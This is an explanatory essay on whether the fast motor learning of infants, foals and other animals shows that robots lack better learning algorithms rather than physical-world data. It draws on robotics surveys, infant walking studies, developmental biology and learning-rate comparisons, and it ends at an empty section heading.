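# Does fast motor learning in animals and humans show that robots lack algorithms rather than data?

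## What is the argument, and what does it mean to call robot data needs "algorithmic"?

In robot learning, engineers train a program to control a robot instead of writing out its movements by hand. The training takes a great deal of recorded or simulated movement. People and animals seem to need far less. A foal walks on its first day, and an adult can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Some writers conclude that robots lack good learning algorithms, the procedures that turn experience into changed behaviour, and that collecting more data is an expensive way round a problem that research could solve directly. The dispute is about sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

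The research group Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expect AI systems to take over AI research and soon afterwards match people at nearly every kind of work. Physical work can follow as soon as the automated researchers find a better algorithm, if that is all robots lack. But if robots lack experience of the physical world, someone has to collect it first, at the speed at which people and machines move.

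### How engineers train a robot

The program that controls a robot is called a policy. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* defines it as a mapping from a state to an action. For a robot arm, the state might be the latest camera images, the joint angles and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and the action might be the next target angle for each joint. Current policies are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts.

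Engineers usually begin with demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person uses controls connected to the robot to move it through a task while a computer records the joint positions and camera images. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes how imitation learning then trains a control policy on these recordings. The training program gives the policy the images and joint positions from one moment, and the policy predicts the robot's next movement. The program compares this prediction with the movement the person made, changes the policy's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process throughout the recording. Because the recordings come from the robot that will do the work, they contain only movements it can make. However, every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. Operators often cannot feel the object they are moving, and, as Potter understands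 it, only a fraction of the recordings end up useful. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) also notes that human movement does not always suit the robot, which may lack the reach, speed or force.

A policy can also learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task, a score called the reward records how well the attempt went, and the training program makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. This is slow on a physical robot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026, *Physical AI*) point out in their survey of the field that attempts use up time, energy and equipment, that someone often has to put the objects back afterwards, and that a failure can break something. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that trial and error takes far too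 long for a learner that knows nothing about the task. His company therefore starts with imitation to give the policy some knowledge, and expects to rely on reinforcement learning later.

Simulation avoids the wear and the waiting. A physics program computes how a virtual robot and virtual objects move, and many copies can run at once. The program tracks the exact position of everything, so it can score each attempt automatically. This works well for robots that walk or fly but poorly for robots that handle objects. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, explains that a grip depends on small deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic differences in the surface, and that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether the robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Gao and colleagues report that a policy that practised in an exact virtual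 copy of one cabinet succeeded every time in simulation but 25% of the time on the real cabinet. Practice on a range of similar but inexact virtual cabinets raised the real-world success rate to 90%.

Robot learning has no equivalent of the internet. Language models train by predicting the next piece of a text, using texts that people had already written for their own reasons. Potter cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of good, accessible text. A robot needs records that pair sensor readings with the motor commands that followed, and hardly anyone had a reason to make these before robot learning existed. Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data. Collection has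 grown quickly since then. In *机器人低质数据泛滥*, a Chinese news report on the glut of poor robot data, Peng (2026) relays a supplier's account that many companies now claim around a million hours of recordings from people using handheld grippers. According to the supplier, one buyer of a million hours found 10% to 20% of them usable.

So most of the growth comes from substitutes for robot recordings. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks data sources by how easily each can grow and how closely it matches a working robot. Sources that grow more easily tend to match less closely. The list below runs from the scarcest source to the most plentiful.

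| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Robots under human or scripted control | Sensor readings, commands and outcomes from the machine itself | A low price: every hour takes hardware, an operator and a reset |
| Handheld grippers that people carry | The gripper's movements, in ordinary homes and workplaces | Readings from a robot's joints |
| Video of people at work | Real physics, skilled hands, everyday variety | Robot commands, which engineers must reconstruct |
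| Simulation | Commands and exact labels at almost no cost per extra hour | Accurate physics, above all in contact |
| Web text, images and video | What objects are, what people use them for, how scenes fit together | Any record of force or consequence |

### The argument step by step

Stated in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Animals and people learn motor skills from little experience.
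2. Robots need far more experience to learn the same skills.
3. The difference lies in the learner, not in the experience available to it.
4. Engineers can write a better learner as software.
5. Therefore research can remove the shortage of robot data.

The main recent statement of the gap is Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. It starts with language. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this difference "close to a million fold". The figure for the person is sound (2,000 words an hour over sixteen waking hours a day comes to 210 million by the age of eighteen), but the ratio reaches a million only near the top of the range for models. At ten trillion tokens it is 50,000. Potter estimates that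 the biggest current models train on tens of trillions, so a fairer figure is about a hundred thousand, which is still a very large gap.

Patel points out that a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced a policy that performs complex, open-ended tasks. He attributes this to how robots learn, and thinks that robots with human sample efficiency would already be doing useful work all over the world. In the June essay, he reports that AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency, but he leaves open whether that can work. In November, he came to expect automated research to bring AI to expert level in every field by 2030.

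Robotics researchers make similar comparisons. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) cites studies in which primates learned to manipulate objects from fewer than five demonstrations and rodents learned behaviours from fewer than ten. It compares these figures with an estimate of about 8,000 demonstrations per task for one two-armed robot system. The comparison is loose because the primates had been handling things for years before the demonstrations, so the count covers only the additional training they needed.

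Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. The amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill depends on at least four things: the learning algorithm, the prior (whatever the learner brings to the task that favours some solutions over others before any practice), the body and its sensors, and the quality of the experience. If a robot needs a thousand times more experience than a person, the two must differ in one or more of these, but the gap alone doesn't show which. To conclude that robots lack algorithms rather than data, a proponent has to attribute most of the gap to the algorithm, or to some part of the prior that a researcher could supply without first collecting the missing data.

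The teleoperation example does help here, because it holds part of the body fixed. If a person can fold a shirt through a pair of robot arms, the arms are good enough to fold a shirt, so when a policy fails with the same arms, the cause lies elsewhere. The control is imperfect, since the operator may be watching directly rather than through the robot's cameras. Peng describes an experiment by a data supplier where this mattered. Operators recorded a robot picking up blocks that lay outside its cameras' initial view, and located the blocks by looking at them directly. A policy trained on these recordings chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than chance. When the operators worked from the robot's own view, and moved only after finding the block in it, the figure rose to 100%. The fault in the first case lay in Q, because the recordings did not contain the reason for the choice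 and no learning algorithm could have recovered it from them.

Some people in the field reject premise 3. Vedder calls robot learning "science rich and data poor" and argues that it will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Even on his account, researchers still have to find out how to make reinforcement learning work on robots, so he and Patel are closer than it might seem from their slogans.

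Premise 4 rests on an existence proof, an argument that something can be built because an instance of it already exists. The instance here is the human brain, which shows that a physical system can reach human sample efficiency, given a human body, genome and childhood. This does not show how hard the design is to find. One commenter on Patel's essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast accepted the proof and added that the search might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods. That figure is a guess, but an existence proof cannot rule it out.

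### Three readings of "algorithmic"

People who call the robot data problem algorithmic can mean quite different things, and the difference decides what a researcher would have to find.

The narrowest reading, which we can call the learning-rule reading, takes "algorithmic" to mean only the procedure that adjusts the policy in response to experience. The claim is then that a better learning rule would let the robot reach the same skill from far fewer examples, even with the same network, reward, starting parameters and recordings. This is a bold claim, but investigating it takes little robot time, because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidate rules on the same recordings and use a robot only for the final trials.

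The closest thing to a direct defence of the argument comes from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in the comments on a 2026 essay, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Byrnes proposes matching a person's experience by giving any known general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then thirty hours of driving a car. He is confident that no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, because a company that had such an algorithm would have used it. The challenge is fair, but the differences he lists between brains and language models extend well past the update rule, and include the layout of circuits in the cortex and the brain's use of a learned model of the world for planning. His case supports the view that the brain has a better design overall, but leaves open how much of the advantage comes from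 the learning rule.

A wider reading, the code reading, counts as algorithmic everything a programmer could write down without any data from a robot. Besides the learning rule, that includes the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the reward, the starting wiring and any division of a task into stages. Patel's June essay fits this reading. Replying to the objection that evolution trained the brain in advance, he suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters (settings that training doesn't change) and good loss functions (the measures of error that learning is meant to reduce). Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, made a similar argument in August 2025. According to KrASIA's *Unitree’s founder disputes VLA consensus, backs video-trained models for robotics*, he thought people were "paying too much attention to foundational data" and should improve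 the architecture of their models. By September, Zhang (2025) reported, he was calling both data and models core problems.

Some evidence supports the code reading. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* compares a single policy for a whole task with two policies run in sequence. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the split improved data efficiency about tenfold. The researchers wrote the split into the system, which required no additional recordings. A tenfold gain is still far short of the 1,600-fold gain needed to go from 8,000 demonstrations to five.

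Physics simulators also fall under the code reading. A simulator can produce thousands of hours of what looks like data, but all of it follows from equations that somebody wrote. Levine described simulation as the way roboticists have traditionally put human knowledge into a machine. He added that experience a system generates for itself lets it rehearse and compare alternatives but adds no information about the world. The friction of a particular fingertip, for example, has to be measured. Sometimes very little measurement is enough. Gao and colleagues describe a team that used less than four minutes of real recordings to adjust its simulation of a humanoid's arms and hands. Of ten policies trained in the best-matching simulation, eight then managed a grasp on the real robot, while none trained in the worst-matching one did.

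The broadest reading, the transfer reading, also counts as algorithmic the priors that a network learns from other data, such as video of people or web text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that fast learning depends largely on the representations a learner already has. On this view, a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice are the last stage of two decades of preparation. Levine's reason for starting with imitation is the same idea applied to robots. Forethought's essay uses more than one reading. It counts the Transformer, an architecture, as a learning algorithm, and it also predicts that practice data AI systems generate for themselves will help.

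Robot learning benefits considerably from transfer. Gao and colleagues describe EgoScale, a system trained on 20,854 hours of human video with labelled hand movements before any robot data. After a further stage that aligned human and robot movement, it succeeded on a many-jointed robot hand about 54 percentage points more often than the same method without the video. They also report that removing web data from the training of one of Physical Intelligence's policies made little difference in familiar settings but hurt its performance with unfamiliar kinds of object, which suggests that the web data contributed more knowledge about objects than skill in moving them. Vedder points to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots on basic tasks without training on those tasks, although its general training included first-person video of people and teleoperation recordings.

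Of the three readings, the transfer reading has the strongest results in robotics but gives the argument's conclusion the least support. A laboratory that needs 20,000 hours of labelled human video has replaced robot data with human data, which someone still had to record and label. The conclusion would follow if researchers found a way to use existing video. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he doubts that anyone will soon recover precise finger movements from it, because the footage is two-dimensional and the tracking is noisy. On this reading, an automated researcher in a data centre must either solve that problem or wait for people to record more video.

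### What counts as data

The word "data" is just as loose. It can refer to lifetime experience, everything a learner has sensed and done since its nervous system began to work, including before birth. It can refer to marginal data, the extra experience needed to teach one new skill to a learner that already has others. It can also include the experience of a learner's ancestors, on the view that natural selection did for animals what training on large datasets does for AI models.

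Estimates of how efficiently humans learn depend heavily on which experience is counted. Patel's teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which is the marginal data. Sixteen years of life at sixteen waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours, so counting lifetime experience makes the same teenager look more than 4,000 times less efficient. Patel gives both counts, and estimates that even the lifetime figure is three to four orders of magnitude below what the self-driving companies Waymo and Tesla have needed. There is no agreed figure for ancestors' experience, because it could have reached the learner only through the genome, which Patel argues is too small to hold much that resembles trained parameters.

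His robot comparison is less careful. It compares the few extra hours a person needs to get used to a new machine with the robots' total of millions of hours, when it should compare totals for both. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, and two million hours of demonstrations is only about seventeen times that. The real gap is at least that large, since the robots have not reached the twenty-year-old's skill and an hour of somebody else's movements is not equivalent to an hour of one's own. Even so, the gap by this count is far smaller than the one between a few hours and a few million. People also dispute how much sight and sound should count toward the human total, which Patel tries to settle by pointing to the intelligence of blind and deaf people.

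The argument is strongest when it compares marginal data, meaning the data a person or a model needs for each new skill. Patel observes that an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, whereas a model already trained on most of the internet still needs large numbers of experts to write examples for each new skill. Evolution and childhood may explain what a person starts with, but they do not obviously explain this difference. In robotics, a new skill usually requires new demonstrations and then hours of further training, according to *HOST* (2026), which presents a method that replaces both with a single video of a person doing the task. Such a method can cut the marginal data to almost nothing while the total data used to train the policy stays the same or grows. Learning a new task from one example is therefore compatible with a severe overall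 shortage of robot data.

Practice that happens inside the learner is harder to classify. Some systems train with a world model, a learned predictor of what will follow an action, so they can rehearse without acting. Byrnes uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing some 40 million games against itself. He supposes that only 100 of those games had needed the real rules and that the rest had taken place in the program's "head". He would still consider the 40 million important to how the program learns, because a person who replays a memory is using time that could have gone to new experience. An engineer who pays for robots and operators by the hour would care about the 100. Both counts are valid for their purposes, but the engineer's is the relevant one for whether the shortage of robot data can be removed.

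## How much practice do infants and newborn animals need before they can walk?

Walking is the most common example for premise 1, that animals and people learn motor skills from little experience. One case is the foal, and another is the child who can only crawl at eleven months but may walk across the room at thirteen. To test the premise, we need to know how much they practise before they can walk. For a long time psychologists had not measured this in infants, because they studied infant walking by coaxing children along a straight mat in a laboratory.

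### Counting steps and falls

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, and her colleagues filmed infants at play and published the results in *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012). Infants played one at a time in a room with toys, stairs and a small slide, with a caregiver present, according to the first-person account in Popular Science's *how far toddlers walk*. More than 130 infants came to the playroom, and the researchers filmed another 15 at home, according to Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*. The videos lasted 15 to 60 minutes, as Asian News International's *Babies learn to walk after dozens of falls per day* reports, and the researchers used them to record steps, falls and the time each infant spent walking or crawling.

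Infants between 12 and 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. They covered 701 metres in that hour, although they were moving for only 32.3% of the time (Jarrett, 2012, *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*). Infants who switch from crawling to walking gain speed and distance, and new walkers fell no more often than experienced crawlers once the researchers allowed for the extra time walkers spend moving.

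The researchers extrapolated the daily figures, since nobody filmed a whole day. They assumed six active hours, which Jarrett describes as half of a toddler's typical waking day, and arrived at 14,208 steps and 102 falls. At that rate, a toddler would take about 2.6 million steps and fall about 18,600 times in six months of walking.

The estimated total depends heavily on the assumption of six hours a day and on the playroom setting where steps were counted. According to the Popular Science account, infants took about 4,000 steps an hour when the caregiver wasn't playing with them. At six hours a day, that would be 4.4 million steps in six months. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* cites a lower estimate of about 9,000 steps a day, or 1.6 million in six months. The hourly average also includes some crawling steps and combines beginners with infants who had been walking for months. Since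 infants step more as they improve, a child would take fewer steps per hour than this average in the first weeks of walking. The evidence supports a range of one to four million steps better than any single number.

These many trials take relatively few hours. Six hours of play a day for six months is about 1,100 hours, and an infant who moves for 32.3% of that time moves for about 350 hours. Robot datasets already reach a million hours. So the claim that people learn to walk from few attempts is wrong, but the claim that they learn from few hours has some merit if we leave out the year before the first step.

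### Whether the practice matters

Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018), in *Development (of Walking)*, draw on a century of research to argue against the early view that walking emerges on schedule as nerves and muscles mature, whatever the child does. The number of days since an infant's first steps is a better predictor of how smoothly and flexibly it walks than its age or body measurements. With experience, infants take longer, narrower and more regular steps, and learn to shorten them before a steep slope. This evidence is a correlation, so infants could still take millions of steps without needing them to learn to walk. Days are also a crude measure of practice, since some infants walk far more in a day than others.

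Randomized trials cited by Adolph and colleagues are more convincing. Infants assigned to a few minutes a day of upright stepping or gentle posture training walked independently at an earlier age. Child-rearing customs agree with these results, though they would prove little alone because families in different cultures differ in much besides how they handle infants. Caregivers in some African and Caribbean cultures exercise their infants vigorously and train them to step, and the infants walk earlier than is typical in the West. In parts of central Asia caregivers bind infants from neck to toe in a cradle, and among the nomadic Ache of Paraguay they carry infants for nearly all their waking hours. Restricting movement in these ways delays the development of posture and locomotion.

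Practice also seems to be specific to the posture in which it happens. In experiments described in *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008), infants faced slopes, gaps and narrow bridges that researchers could adjust until the infant was bound to fall. In their first weeks of crawling, infants plunged down slopes that were too steep for them. After some weeks of crawling they refused the risky slopes, but when they began to walk they made the same mistakes again. In a single session, new walkers avoided a 36-degree slope when on their hands and knees, then tried to walk down it moments later. Infants who could shuffle sideways while holding on to furniture judged a gap in the handrail precisely, yet stepped into a 90-centimetre gap in the floor. Adolph found no sign that experience in one posture carried over to the next, and each new posture took as long to learn as the one before.

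This is a problem for premise 1. An infant that begins to walk has already crawled for months with the same body, eyes and gravity, yet crawling did not reduce the practice it needed for this kind of judgement. In robotics terms, the learner's existing skills did not reduce the additional data it needed for walking.

Once infants have experience in a posture such as walking, however, they adapt very quickly. Experienced walkers handled slopes, gaps and bridges sensibly the first time they met them. When researchers loaded them with lead-weighted shoulder packs, the steepest slope they could manage fell by 4 to 5 degrees, and they treated slopes that had been safe under light packs as risky. Adolph calls this ability "learning to learn", meaning that infants learn how to find out what they can do on unfamiliar ground rather than learning a list of dangerous places.

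### Varied paths and football-playing robots

Infants practise walking haphazardly. Adolph and colleagues report that 30% to 50% of walking bouts last no more than three steps, 73% of paths curve, and 82% of bouts include sideways or backward steps. Only about 40% of bouts lead to a particular place. Experienced walkers also move this way, so poor balance cannot fully explain the pattern.

Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018), in *Variety Wins*, used simulated robots to test whether this variety helps, because researchers cannot make infants walk only in straight lines for a year. They recorded the paths of 90 infants, aged roughly 11 to 19 months, during 20 minutes of free play, and marked the position of each step. They then joined four minutes of walking from each of 15 randomly chosen infants into an hour-long course for a simulated humanoid 57 centimetres tall. Other robots trained on straight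 lines, circles or squares, and one group received no training.

Training adjusted 25 settings of a walking program, such as the height and duration of a step. The search rewarded fast progress towards each target on the course and penalised falls. Teams of eleven robots with the same training then played simulated football, with 1,000 matches for each pair of teams.

| Training course | Matches won | Drawn | Lost |
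|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 |
| No training | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

The infant-trained team's lead over the square-trained team was clear but small, about a quarter of a goal per match. The infant course lasted an hour, while the robots on the straight-line course walked ten segments of nine seconds, so the first tournament cannot fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The second tournament separates them better. Ossmy and colleagues sorted the other 75 infants into five groups of 15 by how much their paths varied in shape, step direction and number of steps, and by how often they stopped, then built a course from each group in the same way. The team whose course scored fairly high on all of these measures won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches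 and lost 54. A team whose course varied a good deal in step direction but little in shape or length lost 3,169.

The body, the walking program and the search procedure were the same throughout, so the difference came from the experience. This supports one side of the robotics dispute by showing that better-chosen data can improve a learner without a change to its algorithm. However, the paper gives only one set of final settings for each course. A thousand matches show reliably which settings lead to better play, but not how often the same course would produce a winner if someone repeated the training.

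The experiment provides much less evidence about how infants learn to walk, because the robots could walk before they trained. Engineers had written the walking program by hand. It chose a path for the torso and worked out where to put the feet, and its starting values came from earlier tests on a physical robot. Untrained robots were stable but slow. An infant has to learn to balance and build the strength to stand on one leg, which the simulation did not model. The simulation also gives no estimate of how many steps an infant needs. Football also rewards turning and stopping, which infants do constantly and a robot on a straight course never practises. The result is best read as evidence that varied practice makes a learner's working gait more useful in new situations.

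### Foals and the clock that starts at conception

A newborn foal has had no practice at walking. Discover's *Why Baby Animals Can Walk So Much Sooner Than Human Infants* explains that animals like it need to be quick because a newborn on open grassland has few places to hide and is more likely to survive if it can soon outrun a predator. Lambs and calves take their first, shaky steps within hours of birth. If these animals learned to walk after birth, they would be the fastest motor learners known.

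Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009), in *A unifying model for timing of walking onset*, argue that the time to walking should be counted from conception rather than birth. They compared 24 species of placental mammals that habitually walk on the ground, drawn from 11 orders. Hoofed animals start to walk within hours of birth, rodents and small carnivores within days or weeks, monkeys and apes after months, and humans after about a year. When time was counted from conception, adult brain mass alone accounted for 94% of the variance between species, and a yes-or-no variable for limb anatomy accounted for another 3.8%. The model accurately predicted the age at which humans start to walk, so human infants are not late for an animal with so large a brain.

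Psouni, Janke and Garwicz (2012), in *Impact of Carnivory on Human Development and Evolution*, explain that the limb variable separates species that can stand with the whole hind foot flat on the ground, such as humans and rodents, from those that cannot, such as hoofed animals. The flat-footed species start walking later. A later review by Charvet and Finlay (2018), in *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, describes the opposite effect, but Psouni and Garwicz worked on the original model, so this section follows their account. Adult brain mass is a proxy for development time, because mammalian brains grow at similar rates and a larger one takes longer to build. Garwicz made much the same point in Live Science's *Study Reveals Why Infants Can't Walk*, saying that humans get a larger brain by allowing more time for it to develop.

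Foals walk within a day of birth and human infants after about a year, but the gap is much smaller when measured from conception. Foals walk about 11 months after conception and human infants about 21 months after, so the gap is about a factor of two. The larger human brain accounts for most of the remaining difference.

Charvet and Finlay attribute early walking in animals such as sheep and elk to longer pregnancies, which mean that the young are born at a later stage of brain development. They draw on a model of brain development that covers 271 events, such as the formation of particular groups of neurons, in 18 species. A mouse goes through these events in about 30 days and a human in about 1,000, in very nearly the same order. Sheep and elk do not go through the sequence unusually fast, and their circuits for walking do not develop ahead of the rest of the brain. We can therefore infer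 very little about how fast lambs learn from the fact that they walk on their first day.

Because the species in the sample differ enormously in brain size and in when they start walking, a model can explain 94% of the variance and still be wrong by weeks for one species. The correlation with brain mass also doesn't show whether animals spend the time before walking growing, practising, or both.

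### Why some children walk earlier than others

Most infants take their first independent steps between 8 and 18 months, and genetic differences explain part of that variation. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking* (Gui, Hollowell and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 70,560 children of European ancestry from Norway, the Netherlands and Britain, and found 11 regions of the genome clearly associated with walking age. Common variants together accounted for about 24% of the differences in walking age, with about 11,900 variants making up 90% of that share. A score built from the variants predicted only 3% to 5.6% of the differences in children outside the sample used to build it. An earlier study of 2,274 pairs of twins in England and Wales, which the paper cites, put the genetic share at 84%. This need not conflict with the 24% figure, because twin studies can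 also pick up the effect of rare variants.

Heritability is the share of the differences between individuals in a particular population that goes with genetic differences, so a figure of 84% does not mean that walking is 84% inborn. If every infant in a city practised equally, practice could not explain why one walked before another, and the heritability of walking age would be high even if no child there could have walked without practice. Something like this may hold for the children in these studies, who grew up in three wealthy European countries with broadly similar habits of child care, where cradle-binding and formal training in stepping are probably uncommon. Genes can also work through practice, for instance by making an infant stronger or more restless, so that it moves more. Gui and colleagues list the opportunity to practise among the likely causes of differences in walking age,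 alongside nutrition, body size and the length of the pregnancy.

One of their findings does fit the comparison between species. In scans of 264 newborns, a genetic tendency towards later walking was associated with larger volumes in several brain areas that control movement, including the cerebellum. Larger brain structures may take longer to mature within a species, as across species. However, the sample is small, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

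### Movement before birth

Animals move long before they are born, so an early walker may have had months of practice that a count starting at birth would miss. Human fetuses move their arms and legs from about 12 weeks, and *Rhythm perception, production, and synchronization during the perinatal period* reports that between 13 and 16 weeks they begin to make rhythmical steps, bending each leg up towards the body and pushing it down. The review *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* notes that such behaviour is especially evident in hoofed animals and guinea pigs, which must move about soon after birth.

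Chickens can walk within hours of hatching. Ryu and Bradley (2009), in *Precocious Locomotor Behavior Begins in the Egg*, recorded the electrical activity of leg muscles in embryos on days 15, 18 and 20 of a 21-day incubation. By day 18, muscles that work together in a step began their bursts of activity at a different time from the muscles that oppose them. The chick therefore has something like a stepping pattern days before it hatches. The recordings do not show whether the embryo learned this pattern by moving or whether its wiring matured without practice.

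Several researchers favour learning, but the quality of their evidence varies. *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* describes fetal movement as a precursor of the infant's exploration, and points out that limbs develop deformities when a disorder leaves a fetus nearly motionless. This shows that growing limbs need movement, but not that the fetus is learning to control them. Fetal rats provide more relevant evidence, because they change their limb movements when something physically constrains them. *Prenatal development of neonatal vocalizations* cites this result as motor learning in the womb. That paper itself studies the mouth movements of fetal marmosets, which become more like the movements newborns make when calling. Learning is a possible explanation there too, but it has not been demonstrated.

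Newborn rodents are useful for testing the effects of early practice because they are born at an early stage of development. A rat's brain reaches the maturity of a full-term human newborn's only about ten days after birth, according to the review *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development*. *Brief early-life motor training induces behavioral changes and alters neuromuscular development* (2025) compared the swimming of mouse pups given a little motor training soon after birth with that of their untrained littermates. As they grow, pups normally paddle with the forelimbs, then with all four limbs, and finally with the hindlimbs alone. Training did not change this sequence or its timing, but it did improve posture. At ten days, all 14 trained pups could hold their heads above water, compared with about 40% of the 11 untrained ones. The groups were small, and swimming is not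 walking, but experiments rarely separate the effect of practice on posture from its effect on the order of limb use.

Sleep may also provide practice. Human newborns sleep for up to 16 hours a day and spend about half of that in rapid eye movement sleep, when the limbs twitch frequently. In rat pups, the command for a twitch starts in the brainstem, the limb jerks, and the sensation travels back to the cerebellum and the cortex. *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development* (2026) found that 74% of the neurons recorded in the rat's motor cortex responded to twitches at 12 days old and 24% at 24 days. A young brain could use these signals to learn which command moves which part of the body. *Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep* (2025) says only that they are "likely" refining the circuits. The pathway from twitch to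 brain is well established in rats, but no one has shown how much an animal's later walking depends on it.

*Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development* presents a simulated fetus in which movements driven by the spine produce sensations, and a simple learning rule uses those sensations to alter the next movements. Such a model can show that learning in the womb is possible with very simple mechanisms, but not that real fetuses learn this way.

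### Which parts mature and which parts need practice

Walking combines several abilities that develop on different schedules. Alternating the legs comes first and depends most on maturation, and newborns do it when held upright. This stepping then seems to disappear, but *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* attributes this to the fat that infants gain in their first two months, which makes their legs too heavy to lift unless they have practised. The basic rhythm is probably part of the animal's innate structure, the part of its prior that its genes specify, although movement before birth may help tune it.

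Strength and balance develop later and seem to determine when infants take their first independent step. Adolph and colleagues note that infants can alternate their legs and want to go places long before they can support themselves on one leg. Exercise brings the first step forward, but only within limits that growth sets. Some features of an efficient gait, such as saving energy by letting the body swing over the standing leg like a pendulum, develop on their own schedule. A smooth gait and good judgement about slopes and gaps depend much more on walking experience. Children reach a mature gait only at five to seven years old, judged against Western university students, whom researchers usually take as the model.

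Sample efficiency is the wrong measure for abilities that come from maturation. If a foal's stepping rhythm comes from growth, the foal did not acquire it through experience, so we can learn a lot about the foal's priors from its first day but nothing about the quality of its learning algorithm. If prenatal movement turns out to contribute much to the rhythm, the foal has learned, but from months of practice that the comparison with robots leaves out.

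Infants practice the learned parts of walking over millions of steps. A defender of premise 1 could fairly object that 2.6 million is the number they take, not the number they need. Nobody knows how many they need, and *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* reports that the amount of leg movement needed before the first steps is also unknown. Infants who spend their first months in a binding cradle must move their legs much less, but no one has counted their movements, and Adolph and colleagues list the effects of early restraint on later skill as an open question. The minimum could be low, but showing that would require an experiment that no one would run on children.

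The slope experiments come closest to the fast learning the premise describes, since an experienced infant walker can handle a new slope on the first attempt. But that infant has been walking for months and could not have done this in its first week of walking. Any case for fast human learning has to start with learners who already have considerable skill and build on it to learn something new.

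## How quickly do animals and adults learn a new skill on top of old ones?

If premise 1 holds for learners who already have skills, an animal or adult that moves well should need little extra data to learn each new one. Psychologists have counted trials for more than a century, so we can check this prediction against many results. The counts vary widely. A rat learns to fear a sound after a single electric shock but needs more than 10,000 attempts to learn to press a lever twice with the right pause in between.

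### Bits per trial

In *Learning, fast and slow*, the neuroscientist Markus Meister (2022) puts cases like these on one scale by comparing the information an animal acquires about a task with the number of trials it needs. He measures the information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. He treats a task as a set of situations, each with one correct action. With m situations and n possible actions in each, there are n to the power m ways to match actions to situations, so an animal that finds the right one has learned m × log₂ n bits. If the animal still makes mistakes after training, Meister subtracts the remaining uncertainty.

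In the shock experiment, the rat has to learn whether to freeze or carry on when it hears a particular sound, which is one bit of information from one trial.

Mice learn a steering task much more slowly. A mouse watches a screen and uses its paws to turn a small steering wheel one way if a pattern appears on the left and the other way if it appears on the right. Learning the task perfectly means learning two bits, one for the correct direction in each situation. The mouse stops improving after about 10,000 trials, when it is right 85% of the time. At that accuracy, 0.61 bits of uncertainty remain for each pattern, so the mouse has learned 0.39 bits per pattern, or 0.78 bits in total. That is about 0.00008 bits per trial, roughly 13,000 times slower than the rat.

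The table below gives more cases from Meister's survey. For tasks that the learner only partly mastered, the number of bits comes from his formulas.

| Learner and task | Bits learned | Trials | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat: fear a sound that came with a shock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse: take the shortest route to water in a labyrinth | 9 | about 10 rewards | 0.9 |
| Cat: find the action that opens a puzzle box | about 8 | 5 to 20 successes | 0.4 to 1.6 |
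| Monkey: reach to one of eight places on a cue | 14 | 8,500 | 0.002 |
| Rat: press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart | 1.7 | 14,000 | 0.0001 |
| Mouse: turn a wheel towards the correct side | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.00008 |
| Golfer: reach professional accuracy | 11 | about 180,000 drives | 0.00006 |

The rates differ by a factor of about 10,000, and the difficulty of the task does not explain the spread. The wheel task is about as simple as a task can be, whereas the labyrinth requires a series of correct decisions. Meister admits that any single figure could be off by a factor of two, which is small compared with the spread. The lever figure may be off by more, since he puts it at 0.55 bits but his own formula and data give about 1.7. With either value, the rat learned at most about a ten-thousandth of a bit per trial.

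### Ten rewards in a labyrinth

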